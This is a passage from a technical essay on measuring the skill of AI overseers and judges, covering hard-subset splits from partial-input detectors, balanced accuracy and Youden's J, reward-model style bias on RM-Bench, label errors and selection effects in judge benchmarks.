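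In an oversight test, it helps to know how an overseer relying only on cues would score on the hard subset. To estimate this, the researcher can build a second detector of a different type, give it the same partial input, and report its score on the hard items alongside the chance rate of 1/K. If the second detector scores 30% where random guessing would score 50%, an overseer's score of 50% is not evidence that she was guessing. She may have followed the cues on some items and checked others properly.

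### Verdicts on single answers

In the choice format, always choosing the first answer scores about 50% if the order is random. This holds in both subsets as long as the detector isn't biased toward a position, which is one reason to have it rate each answer separately. In the verdict format, always giving the same verdict can score differently in the two subsets. The detector may recognize correct answers more easily than wrong ones, and then the subsets contain different proportions of each.

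Suppose a test has 500 correct and 500 wrong answers, and the detector properly labels 90% of the correct ones and 50% of the wrong ones. Its accuracy is 70%, as in the worked test set. The easy subset has 450 correct and 250 wrong answers. The hard subset has 50 correct and 250 wrong answers, so an overseer who calls every answer wrong scores 83% there. The formula for two options would convert this score to 0.67, even though the overseer read nothing.

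The changed proportions can also create a gap between the subsets when the overseer treats them exactly alike. In the table below, each overseer has the same rates of accepting correct answers and rejecting wrong ones in both subsets:

| Overseer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, hard | Balanced accuracy, either subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 95% | 60% | 82.5% | 65.8% | 77.5% |
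| Strict | 60% | 95% | 72.5% | 89.2% | 77.5% |
| Always says "wrong" | 0% | 100% | 35.7% | 83.3% | 50% |

The lenient overseer appears to lose 17 points on the hard subset and the strict one appears to gain 17, but neither difference is related to how either overseer used cues in her judgements.

Balanced accuracy removes the problem by averaging the percentage of correct answers that the overseer accepts and the percentage of wrong answers that she rejects. Each percentage depends on only one kind of answer, so the proportions of correct and wrong answers in the subset do not matter. An overseer who gives the same verdict every time gets 100% on one kind and 0% on the other, which averages to 50%. One who tosses a coin also gets 50% on average.

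### Youden's J

Medical researchers have long used the same two percentages to evaluate diagnostic tests, under the names sensitivity and specificity. Youden's J adds them and subtracts 1:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1 = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1

The second form applies the two-option correction for guessing to balanced accuracy. J is 0 for an overseer that guesses or always gives the same verdict, and 1 for a perfect overseer. Both the lenient and the strict overseer in the table have a J of 0.55.

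Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, give J a more practical meaning. They consider developers who use a judge to measure how often different models do something, such as answer correctly. If a share x of a model's answers is correct, the judge accepts a share:

y = sensitivity × x + (1 − specificity) × (1 − x)

When x rises, y rises by J times as much. Suppose one model answers 60% of questions correctly and another answers 80% correctly. The lenient overseer would accept 73% of the first model's answers and 84% of the second's, while the strict one would accept 38% and 49%. With both overseers, the true difference of 20 points shrinks to 11, which is 0.55 × 20.

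Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 cases in which a developer chooses one of three judges. The best judge was the one that ranked models most accurately by how often they showed a behaviour. Picking the judge with the highest balanced accuracy found the best one 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for plain accuracy. This is unsurprising, because J determines how much of the difference between models remains in the judge's scores. The result is more relevant to oversight experiments meant to compare or reward models than to those that only test whether an overseer catches errors.

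### Kappa and macro-F1 on uneven subsets

Some papers report other measures when one label is more common than the other, and one of the debate studies uses macro-F1. F1 combines precision and recall for a single label. For the label "correct", precision is the share of the overseer's "correct" verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of correct answers that she accepts. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low. Macro-F1 is the ordinary mean of the F1 scores for "correct" and "wrong".

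The next table applies these measures to two overseers in the example with 500 correct and 500 wrong answers. One accepts 80% of correct answers and rejects 80% of wrong ones, both on items with detectable cues and on items without them. The other always says "wrong".

| Measure | 80% on both kinds, full set | 80% on both kinds, hard subset | Always "wrong", full set | Always "wrong", hard subset |
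|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 50% | 83% |
| Balanced accuracy | 80% | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Youden's J | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.45 |

On the hard subset, plain accuracy ranks the overseer who reads nothing above the one with real skill. Macro-F1 ranks them correctly, but the skilled overseer's score drops from 0.80 on the full set to 0.72 on the hard subset, even though her behaviour has not changed. She accepts 40 of the subset's 50 correct answers and 50 of its 250 wrong ones, so her precision on "correct" falls from 80% to 44%. The macro-F1 of a constant verdict also changes, from 0.33 on the full set to 0.45 on the hard subset, so readers need to know the proportions of correct and wrong answers to tell whether a score of 0.45 beats guessing.

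Kappa does give a constant verdict 0 in both cases, but Collot and colleagues argue that it measures consistency between two fallible labellers, and that a correction for chance is irrelevant when the true labels are known. The second argument is hard to reconcile with their preference for J, which also places guessing at 0. Their more persuasive objection is that kappa depends on how common each label is. The skilled overseer's kappa falls from 0.60 to 0.45 on the hard subset, and a researcher could easily mistake that drop for the effect of losing the cues.

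### A hard set where the best judge matches a constant verdict

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models as judges of computer-using agents, which are AI systems that operate websites and applications. A judge reads the record of an agent's attempt at a task and decides whether it succeeded. The full set has 1,019 attempts, of which 43% succeeded. OSReward-Hard contains 284 of them, mostly ones on which the human annotators had disagreed before senior reviewers settled the label. The researchers deliberately included a higher share of failures in this subset, so only about 30% of its attempts succeeded. These proportions cause the same difficulty as in the 2018 split, although OSReward-Hard, unlike the hard subset in that split, was not selected with a partial-input detector.

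The best judge, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 89.7% on the full set and 69.7% on OSReward-Hard, where a judge that always answered "fail" would also score 69.7%. Sun and colleagues point this out and also report balanced accuracy, which is 69.7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 50% for the judge that always answers "fail". Claude Opus 4.8 recognized about 70% of the successes and about 70% of the failures, so it clearly had some skill (J = 0.39).

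Other judges change places when the measure changes:

| Judge on OSReward-Hard | Accuracy | Successes accepted | Failures caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.7% | 69.8% | 69.7% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.0% | 62.8% | 63.1% | 63.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59.5% | 47.7% | 64.6% | 56.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2% | 90.7% | 45.5% | 68.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 31.1% | 98.8% | 1.5% | 50.2% |

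Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 have almost the same accuracy, but their balanced accuracies differ by 12 points. Qwen3-VL-30B scored 31.1% because it accepted nearly every attempt and most attempts were failures, although such a low score could look like that of a systematically wrong judge.

Balanced accuracy also better measures how much harder the hard set is. From the full set to the hard set, plain accuracy fell by 20 to 43 points, depending on the judge, while balanced accuracy fell by 19 to 34 points. Some of the largest drops in plain accuracy therefore came partly from the extra failures, but every judge still did much worse on the selected attempts.

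### Reporting both error rates

Two overseers with the same balanced accuracy can make opposite mistakes, as the lenient and strict ones do. This matters because accepting a wrong answer may do much more harm than rejecting a correct one. Collot and colleagues therefore advise researchers to look at the separate rates too.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) gives an example of how lopsided the errors can be. Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against lists of ten points each. It was wrong on 4.72% of its verdicts and had a balanced accuracy of about 95%. It accepted 10.4% of the absent points but rejected only 0.1% of the present ones. Zhu recommends reporting both rates against known labels. He also computes the value each statistic would take for a judge that makes no errors. For a hard subset, it is worth doing the same for a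 judge that flips a coin, one that always accepts and one that always rejects.

The smaller class adds the most uncertainty to balanced accuracy. In the example above, the hard subset has only 50 correct answers, yet they determine half of the score. If the overseer accepts 40 of them (80%), the 95% interval for that rate runs from 67% to 89%. If it rejects 80% of the 250 wrong answers, the interval runs from 75% to 84%. A detector that calls every answer correct would leave no correct answers in the hard subset, so balanced accuracy there would be undefined.

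A researcher can avoid this by adjusting the detector before making the split. The hard subset consists of the correct answers that the detector rejected and the wrong answers that it accepted. If half the answers in the test are correct and the detector accepts exactly half, those two groups must be the same size. The detector in the example accepted 700 answers out of 1,000. If the researcher had ranked the answers in each fold by the detector's rating and counted only the top half as accepted, both subsets would have contained equal numbers of correct and wrong answers. This doesn't require looking at the labels in the held-out fold, but each fold must be balanced.

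## Does accuracy on the hard subset measure the overseer's real skill?

In the worked test set, the overseer's hard score of 70% matched her accuracy on items without a cue. Researchers usually want the hard score to measure this accuracy, because it shows how well she judges from the content alone. The two matched because there were no misleading cues, every label was right, the hard items were no more difficult than the others, and the detector's mistakes were unrelated to hers. Any of these conditions can fail in a real test, and the hard score can then be wrong by 10 points or more.

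### Misleading cues

Suppose every item in a choice-format test has a cue, and the cue points to the correct answer on 70% of the items. The detector always follows the cue, so 70% of the items are easy and 30% are hard. The overseer follows the cue on a random half of the items and judges the other half on their content, with 80% accuracy.

| Subset | Accuracy when she follows the cue | Accuracy when she judges the content | Overall |
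|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| Hard | 0% | 80% | 40% |

Her full score is 75% (0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 40), so none of the three scores equals the 80% that describes her judgement. The hard score is the furthest from it, and correcting it for guessing gives −0.20, even though she judges content well whenever she tries.

In this example a researcher could work backwards. The gap between the easy and hard scores, 0.50, is the share of items on which she follows the cue, so:

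accuracy on content = hard accuracy / (1 − (easy accuracy − hard accuracy)) = 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80

This formula works only if every item has a cue and the overseer either follows it completely or ignores it. In the worked test set, where no cue misleads, the formula gives 84% instead of the correct 70%. The researcher can't tell which situation applies from the easy and hard scores alone.

It is safer to sort the items into three groups by whether the cue helps, misleads or is absent. The score on items without the cue is the best estimate of skill, and the other two scores show how much the cue raises or lowers accuracy. If every item has the cue, the researcher has to write some without it. For the footbridge item, this means rewriting the wrong answer to match the length and style of the correct one, as the careful builder did. The researcher could then pad the correct answer instead to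 see whether the overseer rejects it.

### Nine pairs per question

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) built a whole test this way, called *RM-Bench*. It evaluates reward models, which score answers in place of human judges when developers train a language model. A reward model is right about a pair if it scores the correct answer higher, so guessing yields 50%.

The test has about 1,300 prompts in four areas: chat, mathematics, code and safety. For chat, the researchers had GPT-4o write a correct answer and then insert factual errors into it. For mathematics and code, they sampled several answers from GPT-4o and kept one that passed an automatic check and one that failed. For safety, one answer complies with the request and the other refuses, and the refusal is correct only when the request is harmful.

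They then varied length and formatting. GPT-4o tends to write long answers in Markdown, a simple code for headings, lists and bold type. The researchers had it remove the Markdown without changing the content, and then summarize the plain version. Each prompt therefore has a correct and a wrong answer in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown. Pairing every correct answer with every wrong one gives nine pairs:

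- In the three easy pairs, the correct answer has the more elaborate style.
- In the three normal pairs, both answers have the same style.
- In the three hard pairs, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

The researchers defined the groups by style, without a detector, so lucky guesses don't affect the sorting. One of their examples shows how style can decide a verdict. One reward model gave a score of 4.48 to a correct sentence saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence false but lowered its score only to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the false sentence raised its score to 4.66.

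Liu, Yao and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models. These six are among the 20 with the highest average accuracy:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| URM-LLaMa-3-8B | 80.2% | 69.9% | 51.5% |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% |
| Mistral-RM-for-RAFT | 88.4% | 66.5% | 33.1% |
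| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

Thirteen of the top 20 scored below 50% on the hard pairs. Skywork-Reward, which had the best average, scored 28.4% on the hard math pairs and 30.7% on the hard code pairs. But all 20 scored between 64.8% and 74.7% on the normal pairs, so each could tell correct answers from wrong ones to some extent.

The 20 models' scores span 36 points on hard pairs but only 10 on normal pairs. URM-LLaMa-3-8B and BTRM-Qwen2-7B are 0.2 points apart on normal pairs and 17 points apart on hard ones. The correct answer in a hard pair is the plainer one, so a ranking by hard accuracy would mostly reflect how strongly each model favors long, formatted answers. SOLAR, which favors plainer answers, did best on the hard pairs and scored slightly higher on them than on normal pairs.

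We can also use the normal scores to check the formula for working backwards. For Skywork-Reward, the formula gives 81%, but the model scored 74.7% when the styles matched. For BTRM-Qwen2-7B, it gives 79%, but the model scored 69.7%. The formula assumes that an overseer either follows the cue or ignores it, but a reward model combines content and style in a single number, as the scores for Schrödinger's cat suggest.

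Even the normal pairs contain a slight length cue. In chat, the detailed wrong answers average 406 tokens (words or parts of words), while the detailed correct ones average 351. The Markdown versions differ by a similar proportion. This puts a model that prefers long answers at a slight disadvantage on these pairs too, so its normal score may understate its skill.

### Raising the hard score without raising skill

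Several groups have since tried to make reward models less sensitive to style, and RM-Bench's hard accuracy is a common measure of success. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, estimated how each pair in a reward model's training data affected its performance on the easy, normal and hard groups. They then gave more weight to pairs expected to help on the hard group and less to pairs expected to help on the easy one, and trained the model again. Their results for a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B, averaged over five training runs, were:

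| Pairs | Easy, before and after | Normal, before and after | Hard, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All areas | 87.6% → 73.6% | 70.6% → 69.1% | 42.4% → 56.6% |
| Chat | 90.5% → 65.5% | 73.2% → 74.3% | 29.9% → 65.9% |
| Code | 73.0% → 73.2% | 52.2% → 52.9% | 29.1% → 29.4% |
| Harmless requests that sound alarming | 96.3% → 52.2% | 92.2% → 75.4% | 74.9% → 89.1% |

Overall, hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points while normal accuracy fell by 1.5. The new model relies less on style, which is useful, but it is no better at telling correct answers from wrong ones of the same style. In chat, hard accuracy more than doubled and normal accuracy rose by about a point. In code, the model was already close to guessing when the styles matched, so it decided many of the other pairs by style.

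The last row shows most clearly why the hard score should not be reported alone. The overseer should favor answering a harmless request, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. After retraining, hard accuracy on these requests rose by 14 points, but normal accuracy fell by 17. Wang and colleagues traced the drop in normal accuracy to a small class of training pairs in which the rejected response was a short refusal. They also tried reweighting the training data by length alone, but this overcorrected and left hard accuracy above easy accuracy.

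Their method used RM-Bench to set the weights, so the gains were not measured on an unseen test. Accuracy fell by 1.4 points on RewardBench 2, which they used only to choose settings.

Other methods show a similar trade-off. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared a reward model's internal activity on answers with and without Markdown, found ten features that responded to the formatting, and switched them off. This raised hard accuracy by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models and preserved overall accuracy. For the model with the largest gain, Wang and colleagues quote changes of −5.5 points on easy pairs, −0.2 on normal pairs and +10.3 on hard pairs. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports that existing methods consistently lowered easy accuracy while raising hard accuracy.

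Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, edited five reward models and raised their mean hard accuracy from 52.5% to 60.8%. Two of the five started below 50%. The main results include only hard accuracy, so readers can't tell how much of the gain comes from better judgement and how much from a weaker preference for style. Hard scores from different papers also may not be comparable. Internlm2-7b-reward scored 45.1% in the original study and 58.3% in *BiasReducer*. Part of the difference may come from the averaging, since the original study weights the four areas equally, while *BiasReducer*'s formula weights every pair equally.

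### Wrong labels

A detector can also land an item in the hard subset by being right when the answer key is wrong. Suppose the key is wrong on 3% of 1,000 two-option items, and a detector picks the truly correct answer 90% of the time, whatever the key says:

1. On the 970 items with a correct label, the detector disagrees with the key 97 times.
2. On the 30 items with a wrong label, it picks the truly correct answer 27 times, so it disagrees with the key on those too.
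3. The hard subset has 97 + 27 = 124 items, and 27 of them (22%) have the wrong label.

Only three of the 876 items in the easy subset have the wrong label. On the hard subset, an overseer who is truly right 80% of the time on every kind of item would score 67%, and a perfect overseer would score 78%.

In general, if e is the share of wrong labels and a is the detector's accuracy on the true labels:

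share of hard items with a wrong label = ea / (ea + (1 − e)(1 − a))

Better detectors make fewer real mistakes, so the same 30 wrong labels take up more of the hard subset:

| Detector's true accuracy | Hard items per 1,000 | Share with a wrong label | Hard score of an 80% overseer | Hard score of a perfect overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 3% | 78% | 97% |
| 70% | 312 | 7% | 76% | 93% |
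| 90% | 124 | 22% | 67% | 78% |
| 98% | 49 | 60% | 44% | 40% |

In the last row, the imperfect overseer beats the perfect one, because most of the labels that mark her are wrong.

These figures assume that the detector predicts the truth, but in constructed tests many cues reveal how the builder produced an answer. In one dataset, Recchia and colleagues found four corrupted solutions that still reached the right final answer. If corrupted solutions tend to be wordy, a detector would mark those four as wrong because of their style. This would match their labels in the answer key, so they would go into the *easy* subset. Wrong labels therefore concentrate among the hard items when the detector uses general knowledge of the subject, but not when it recognizes the builder's habits.

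Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured how much more common wrong labels are among images that classifiers repeatedly get wrong. The images came from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Two other groups had already relabelled its 50,000 validation images by hand, and according to the newer relabelling, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. The share was 28% among the quarter of images that one standard classifier got wrong, and 61% among the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers tested got wrong.

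Guo's classifiers see the whole image, so they are much better at the task than most partial-input detectors, and ImageNet has a high rate of label errors. Such errors should have less effect on an oversight test sorted by a weak detector. However, that test's labels may also contain errors, because Recchia and colleagues' clinicians often disagreed with the answer key.

The remedy is to have someone with the full input recheck the labels. Guo took the 5,735 images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong and kept the 444 that both relabellings agreed showed only the labelled category. The accuracy of 36 other models rose from 22% on the full set to 44% on the images kept. About half of the apparent difficulty came from selecting doubtful images, but the remaining images were still hard. ImageNet-A, another collection of images that a classifier got wrong, suggests that human review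 can prevent the problem. After the filtering, its builders had people pick out clear images of single objects. An annotator working for Guo found wrong labels on 10% of the images he could judge, about the same as in ImageNet overall.

Checking only the hard items would miss some errors. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), experts reviewed ImageNet images whose labels an algorithm had flagged as suspicious, along with unflagged images. The flagged images had more errors, but about 16% of the unflagged ones also had label errors, counting images with several valid labels as errors. The checker should therefore also see a random sample of easy items, without knowing which subset each item came from.

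After correcting labels, the researcher needs to redo the split, because reversing the label of a two-option item in the hard subset makes the detector's prediction right and moves the item to the easy subset. In the example with 3% wrong labels, 27 items would leave the hard subset and three would join it. The 80% overseer would then score 80% on the 100 items in the new hard subset.

### Topic and real difficulty

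Even with perfect labels and no misleading cues, the hard subset can have a different mix of subjects from the full test. Suppose a test has 500 items about engineering reports and 500 about drug trials. Using subject knowledge, the detector gets 90% of the engineering items right, but it performs at chance on the trials. The overseer uses no cues and scores 90% on engineering and 70% on trials.

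| Topic | Easy items | Hard items | Overseer's accuracy in both subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| Drug trials | 250 | 250 | 70% |
| All | 700 | 300 | 82.9% easy, 73.3% hard |

Her hard score is nearly seven points below her full score of 80%, only because five sixths of the hard items are about drug trials. The researcher can correct this by calculating accuracy for each topic within the hard subset and weighting the topics as in the full test, which gives 80% again. The corrected score is less precise, though, because only 50 of the hard items are about engineering.

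Differences in difficulty are harder to correct because items aren't labeled by difficulty. Evaluators could record how long experts need to check each answer against the document, then compare items from the easy and hard subsets that take about the same time. The measure of difficulty should not come from the detector or the overseer, because that would reintroduce their mistakes into the comparison.

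When Gururangan and colleagues introduced the split in 2018, they also warned that discarding the easy items to get a clean dataset could create new artifacts. In their example, the word "no" usually indicates a contradiction. If a researcher removes every contradiction containing "no", the word remains mostly in neutral and entailment items, so it becomes a sign that the label is *not* contradiction.

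Suppose 100 hypotheses contain "no" and 80 of them are contradictions. A detector that labels all 100 as contradictions puts those 80 in the easy subset and the other 20 in the hard one. A model that also labels all 100 as contradictions gets those 20 wrong, even though it might have understood the sentences without the word. A model that has learned to avoid "contradiction" after "no" is more likely to get the 20 right, even without reading the premise. The hard score would be too low for the first model and could be too high for the second.

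They also warn that easy items can test real knowledge. Workers often made an entailment by replacing a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". A detector learns that "animal" usually goes with entailment, but judging the pair from both sentences still requires knowing that a dog is an animal. Likewise, a detector may predict the footbridge answer from general knowledge, but an overseer who finds page 41 and checks the cause has done what the test requires. Ignoring all such items would discard evidence of her skill.

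Gururangan and colleagues also pointed out that an artifact is a fault in how the items are distributed and doesn't make any single item incorrect. They suggested balancing artifacts across the labels instead of removing them. In an oversight test, this means making the correct answer the longer one in half of the items, which removes the length cue but keeps every topic and kind of error.

### Selecting on the judges' own errors

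Some researchers instead build the hard subset from items that current models get wrong. Using that subset to evaluate the same models is circular. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* includes one subset made this way and another designed to avoid the problem.

Both start from 2,092 pairs of answers to questions in medicine, law, science, mathematics, logic and general knowledge. GPT-4o expanded each correct answer into a short explanation and wrote a flawed counterpart with one of four equally common errors: an invented fact, a reversed logical relationship, an overstatement, or a missing essential condition. Seven language models judged which answer in each pair was better, and most of them scored above 90% on most measures, which left little room to compare them.

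Hard-Empirical contains the 245 pairs on which at least one of the seven judges was wrong in the original answer order. For Hard-Constructed, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro try to make about 288 pairs harder by adding a minor flaw to the correct answer and one or two true statements to the flawed answer, while keeping the planted error. This succeeded for 139 pairs.

| | Hard-Empirical | Hard-Constructed |
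|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 245 | 139 |
| Share with an invented fact | 62% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, all pairs | 89.7% | 76.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, all pairs | 80.5% | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini, all pairs | about 27% | 51.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, omissions | 59.2% | 36.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, omissions | 70.5% | 33.3% |

GPT-4o-mini's score of 27% follows from the paper's other figures. Selection alone could produce a score this low, although it looks like the score of a judge following a misleading cue. Hard-Empirical includes every pair that at least one of the seven judges got wrong in the original order, so it keeps all of a judge's errors and discards most of its successes.

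A judge with 95% accuracy on all 2,092 pairs makes about 105 errors and would score 57% on the 245 selected pairs. A judge with 98% accuracy makes about 42 errors and would score 83%. The accuracy gap between any two of the seven judges grows by a factor of 2,092/245, or about 8.5. Their overall ranking on those verdicts is the same as on the full set, so the wider gaps provide no new evidence about which judge is better.

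An eighth judge would have an unfair advantage. If it also made 105 errors on the full set, but only 60 of them were on the selected pairs, it would score 76% on those pairs, compared with 57% for an equally accurate judge that took part in the selection.

The weakest judges also determine much of what the subset contains. Invented facts make up 62% of Hard-Empirical, compared with 25% of the full set. GPT-4o-mini scored 12.5% on the 152 pairs with invented facts, so it got roughly 130 wrong, which is more than half the number of pairs in the subset. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 92.4% on the same 152 pairs. "Hard" here largely means hard for GPT-4o-mini, which helps explain why Hard-Constructed was more difficult for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

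Claude Haiku 4.5's apparent advantage over Claude Sonnet 4.5 at noticing omissions disappeared on the independent subset. Haiku was 11.3 points better on Hard-Empirical but 3.4 points worse on Hard-Constructed, which had only 30 pairs and wide intervals. A judge's overall accuracy still did not predict how well it noticed omissions. The two judges with the best scores on omissions, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o-mini, were the third weakest and the weakest overall.

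Hard-Constructed also has limits. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which made the pairs harder, is one of the seven judges, although it ranked only third. Adding a flaw to the correct answer also makes it less clear which answer is better, so some labels could be doubtful. Still, a subset like this is better for comparing judges because the judges' errors don't determine which pairs it includes. Similarly, using a detector unrelated to the overseers keeps their errors from determining the partial-input split.

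### Repeated detector runs

Running a detector repeatedly, as AFLite does, can separate some lucky guesses from stable successes. *Getting Sick After Seeing a Doctor?* (2023), a study of how models work out the order of events, used a filter of this kind with 20 classifiers and a cut-off of 0.8 for the share of correct predictions. Phang and colleagues adapted the filter for test sets by training the classifiers only on separate training items.

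Suppose a researcher applies the 0.8 cut-off to the worked test set and gets 20 predictions for every item. An item passes if at least 17 are right. If the classifiers guess independently on an item without a cue, this happens with a probability of about 0.13%, so only about one of the 600 items without cues would pass. The researcher can then sort the items into three groups:

- Stable successes are right at least 17 times and should mostly have a helpful cue.
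- Stable failures are right at most three times and may have a misleading cue.
- The rest have no cue that the detector can use reliably.

This method would recover the 400 items with cues almost perfectly, and the overseer would score about 70% on the middle group. It approximates RM-Bench's three groups when nobody knows the cue in advance.

In practice, the runs are not independent. They use the same type of classifier, the same features and overlapping training items, so they tend to repeat each other's mistakes. If the average correlation between runs is r, a standard formula gives the number of independent runs that would be equally informative:

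equivalent independent runs = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Twenty runs with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to about three independent runs. Suppose all 20 classifiers share an arbitrary habit that makes them give the same answer as each other on half of the 600 items without cues. By luck, about 150 of those items become stable successes and 150 become stable failures. The easy group then has 550 items, 27% of which have no useful cue, and the researcher may mistake the 150 stable failures for items with misleading cues.

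Using different kinds of detector, such as a word-based classifier and a language model, reduces the correlation. The researcher can also estimate how much luck remains by scrambling the training labels once, training all 20 classifiers on the result, and counting the items that at least 17 of them still get right. Those successes can't come from real cues, because the scrambled labels contain no information about the answers.

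Repeated testing doesn't correct wrong labels, and selecting items that fail repeatedly can increase the share that are mislabeled. Guo showed the 66 classifiers eight new crops of each image they had all got wrong, and they predicted the original label only 0.7% of the time. These failures were very stable, but most of the labels were wrong. A stable failure is therefore a reason to check the item's label before looking for a misleading cue.

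### Which way the hard score errs

The hard score understates the overseer's skill when the overseer follows the same misleading cues as the detector, when wrong labels are concentrated in the hard subset, or when the hard items cover more difficult subjects. It also understates skill when the overseer's own errors were used to select the hard items. These effects can add up, so a poor hard score is weak evidence of poor judgement until the researcher has checked for them.

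Accuracy on the hard subset overstates the overseer's skill when she leans against the cue. If the overseer with 80% accuracy on content picked the answer opposite to the cue half the time and judged on content the other half, she would score 90% on the hard items and 40% on the easy ones. SOLAR shows a mild form of this on RM-Bench, and training a model to resist a cue can cause it. A cue that the detector missed can also raise the hard score.

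Accuracy on the hard subset is about right as a measure of the overseer's skill when the detector's errors are mostly due to chance on items without cues, a fresh check has confirmed the labels, and the mix of topics matches the full test. The best way to confirm the score is to compare it with the overseer's accuracy on items written without the known cues. If the two scores differ by more than chance allows, the score on the specially written items is the better estimate of her skill.

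## Does a gap between the subsets show that the overseer used the cues?

In the worked test set of 1,000 items, the overseer scored 87.1% on the easy subset and 70% on the hard one. Two different people could have earned those scores. A cue-follower picks the answer the cue favors on the 400 items that have a cue, gets them all right, and checks the other 600 against the documents. A checker never notices the cue and checks every item against the documents. She also gets all 400 right, because their answers happen to be on pages that are easy to find. The detector's success shows that both people could have used the cue, but not which of them did.

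### Two readings of the gap

Gururangan and colleagues had good reasons for concluding from their split that language inference models rely heavily on artifacts. Training rewards a model for using anything that predicts the label, and the hypothesis alone often predicts it. All three models tested also lost 20 to 30 points on the hard subset. If the models were ignoring the artifacts, such similar losses would need another explanation, such as harder items.

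Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, replied that this conclusion is premature. They imagine a person learning the task from examples that contain artifacts. She has to use the artifacts if the teacher hides the premises, but if she sees everything, she may learn to do the task properly even though the artifacts are still there. On this view, a successful detector is a warning that the model might be ignoring the premise, and it takes a further test to show whether it is.

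They first trained two copies of RoBERTa on SNLI, one with only the hypotheses and the other with both premises and hypotheses. The first had an accuracy of 0.70 and the second 0.91. The second was also generally more confident in the correct labels. So the premise helped, but the model might still have ignored it whenever the hypothesis alone was enough to predict the label.

### Reversing the label by editing the premise

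To test that possibility, Srikanth and Rudinger took items that a simple model had labeled correctly and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed, but kept the hypothesis the same. In one item, the original premise describes a little girl walking an ox in a green field, and the hypothesis describes her riding it in a desert, so the correct label is contradiction. In the new premise, she sits on the ox as it carries her through the Sahara, so the correct label becomes entailment, but any cue in the hypothesis still points to contradiction.

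They edited 300 SNLI items, 50 for each of the six possible changes of label. They edited another 300 from δ-SNLI, a related test in which a third sentence makes the hypothesis either more or less likely. For example, learning that a man in a restaurant is browsing a menu makes it less likely that he is eating. They kept the third sentence, because it contains the cues, and rewrote the hypothesis. One of them made the edits, and the other labeled the results without seeing the intended labels.

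RoBERTa, with all the sentences in view, had these accuracies on the edited items:

| Test | Label before the edit | Label after the edit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Entailment | Neutral | 0.76 |
| SNLI | Entailment | Contradiction | 0.76 |
| SNLI | Neutral | Entailment | 0.42 |
| SNLI | Neutral | Contradiction | 0.78 |
| SNLI | Contradiction | Entailment | 0.90 |
| SNLI | Contradiction | Neutral | 0.78 |
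| δ-SNLI | Less likely | More likely | 0.76 |
| δ-SNLI | More likely | Less likely | 0.75 |

Srikanth and Rudinger write that accuracy was consistently above 70%, but it was 42% (21 of 50) when the label changed from neutral to entailment. The 95% interval for that result, 29% to 56%, includes the 33% expected from guessing. They do not discuss this exception. A stated purpose is a common cue for "neutral", so the model may have kept following it even when the new premise confirmed the purpose.

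RoBERTa's six SNLI accuracies average 73%, compared with 91% on the ordinary test. Part of the drop may come from debatable labels. The second researcher's labels agreed with the intended ones at a kappa of 0.78, or about 85% of the time, so RoBERTa scored about 12 points below a careful reader.

The researchers also tested a word-counting model, which saw the full input but used only words and short runs of adjacent words. It scored 16% on the edited SNLI items and 24.3% on the δ-SNLI items, well below the 33% and 50% expected from guessing. This makes it unlikely that the edits introduced simple word patterns that RoBERTa could have used to predict the new labels. The low scores are partly due to how the items were selected. The word-counting model had labeled many of them correctly before the edit, so repeating its old answer on those items would be wrong.

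A model that relied only on the hypothesis would also have scored far below chance on the SNLI items. RoBERTa must have used the premise on most of them, although cues probably still misled it on some. RoBERTa is stronger than the three models from 2018, so the experiment does not show how much they relied on artifacts.

### Two edits for testing an overseer

Srikanth and Rudinger changed which answer was correct without removing the cue. To do this with the footbridge item, an experimenter would rewrite the report so that the corroded handrail bolts led to the closure and the cables were a routine repair. The question and the two answers stay the same, so a detector that doesn't see the report makes the same prediction as before. The long, fussy answer is now correct, so an overseer who checks the report will switch to it, while one who prefers short answers will not. The experimenter doesn't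 need to know what the cue is, but has to change every passage that bears on the answer, including any summary.

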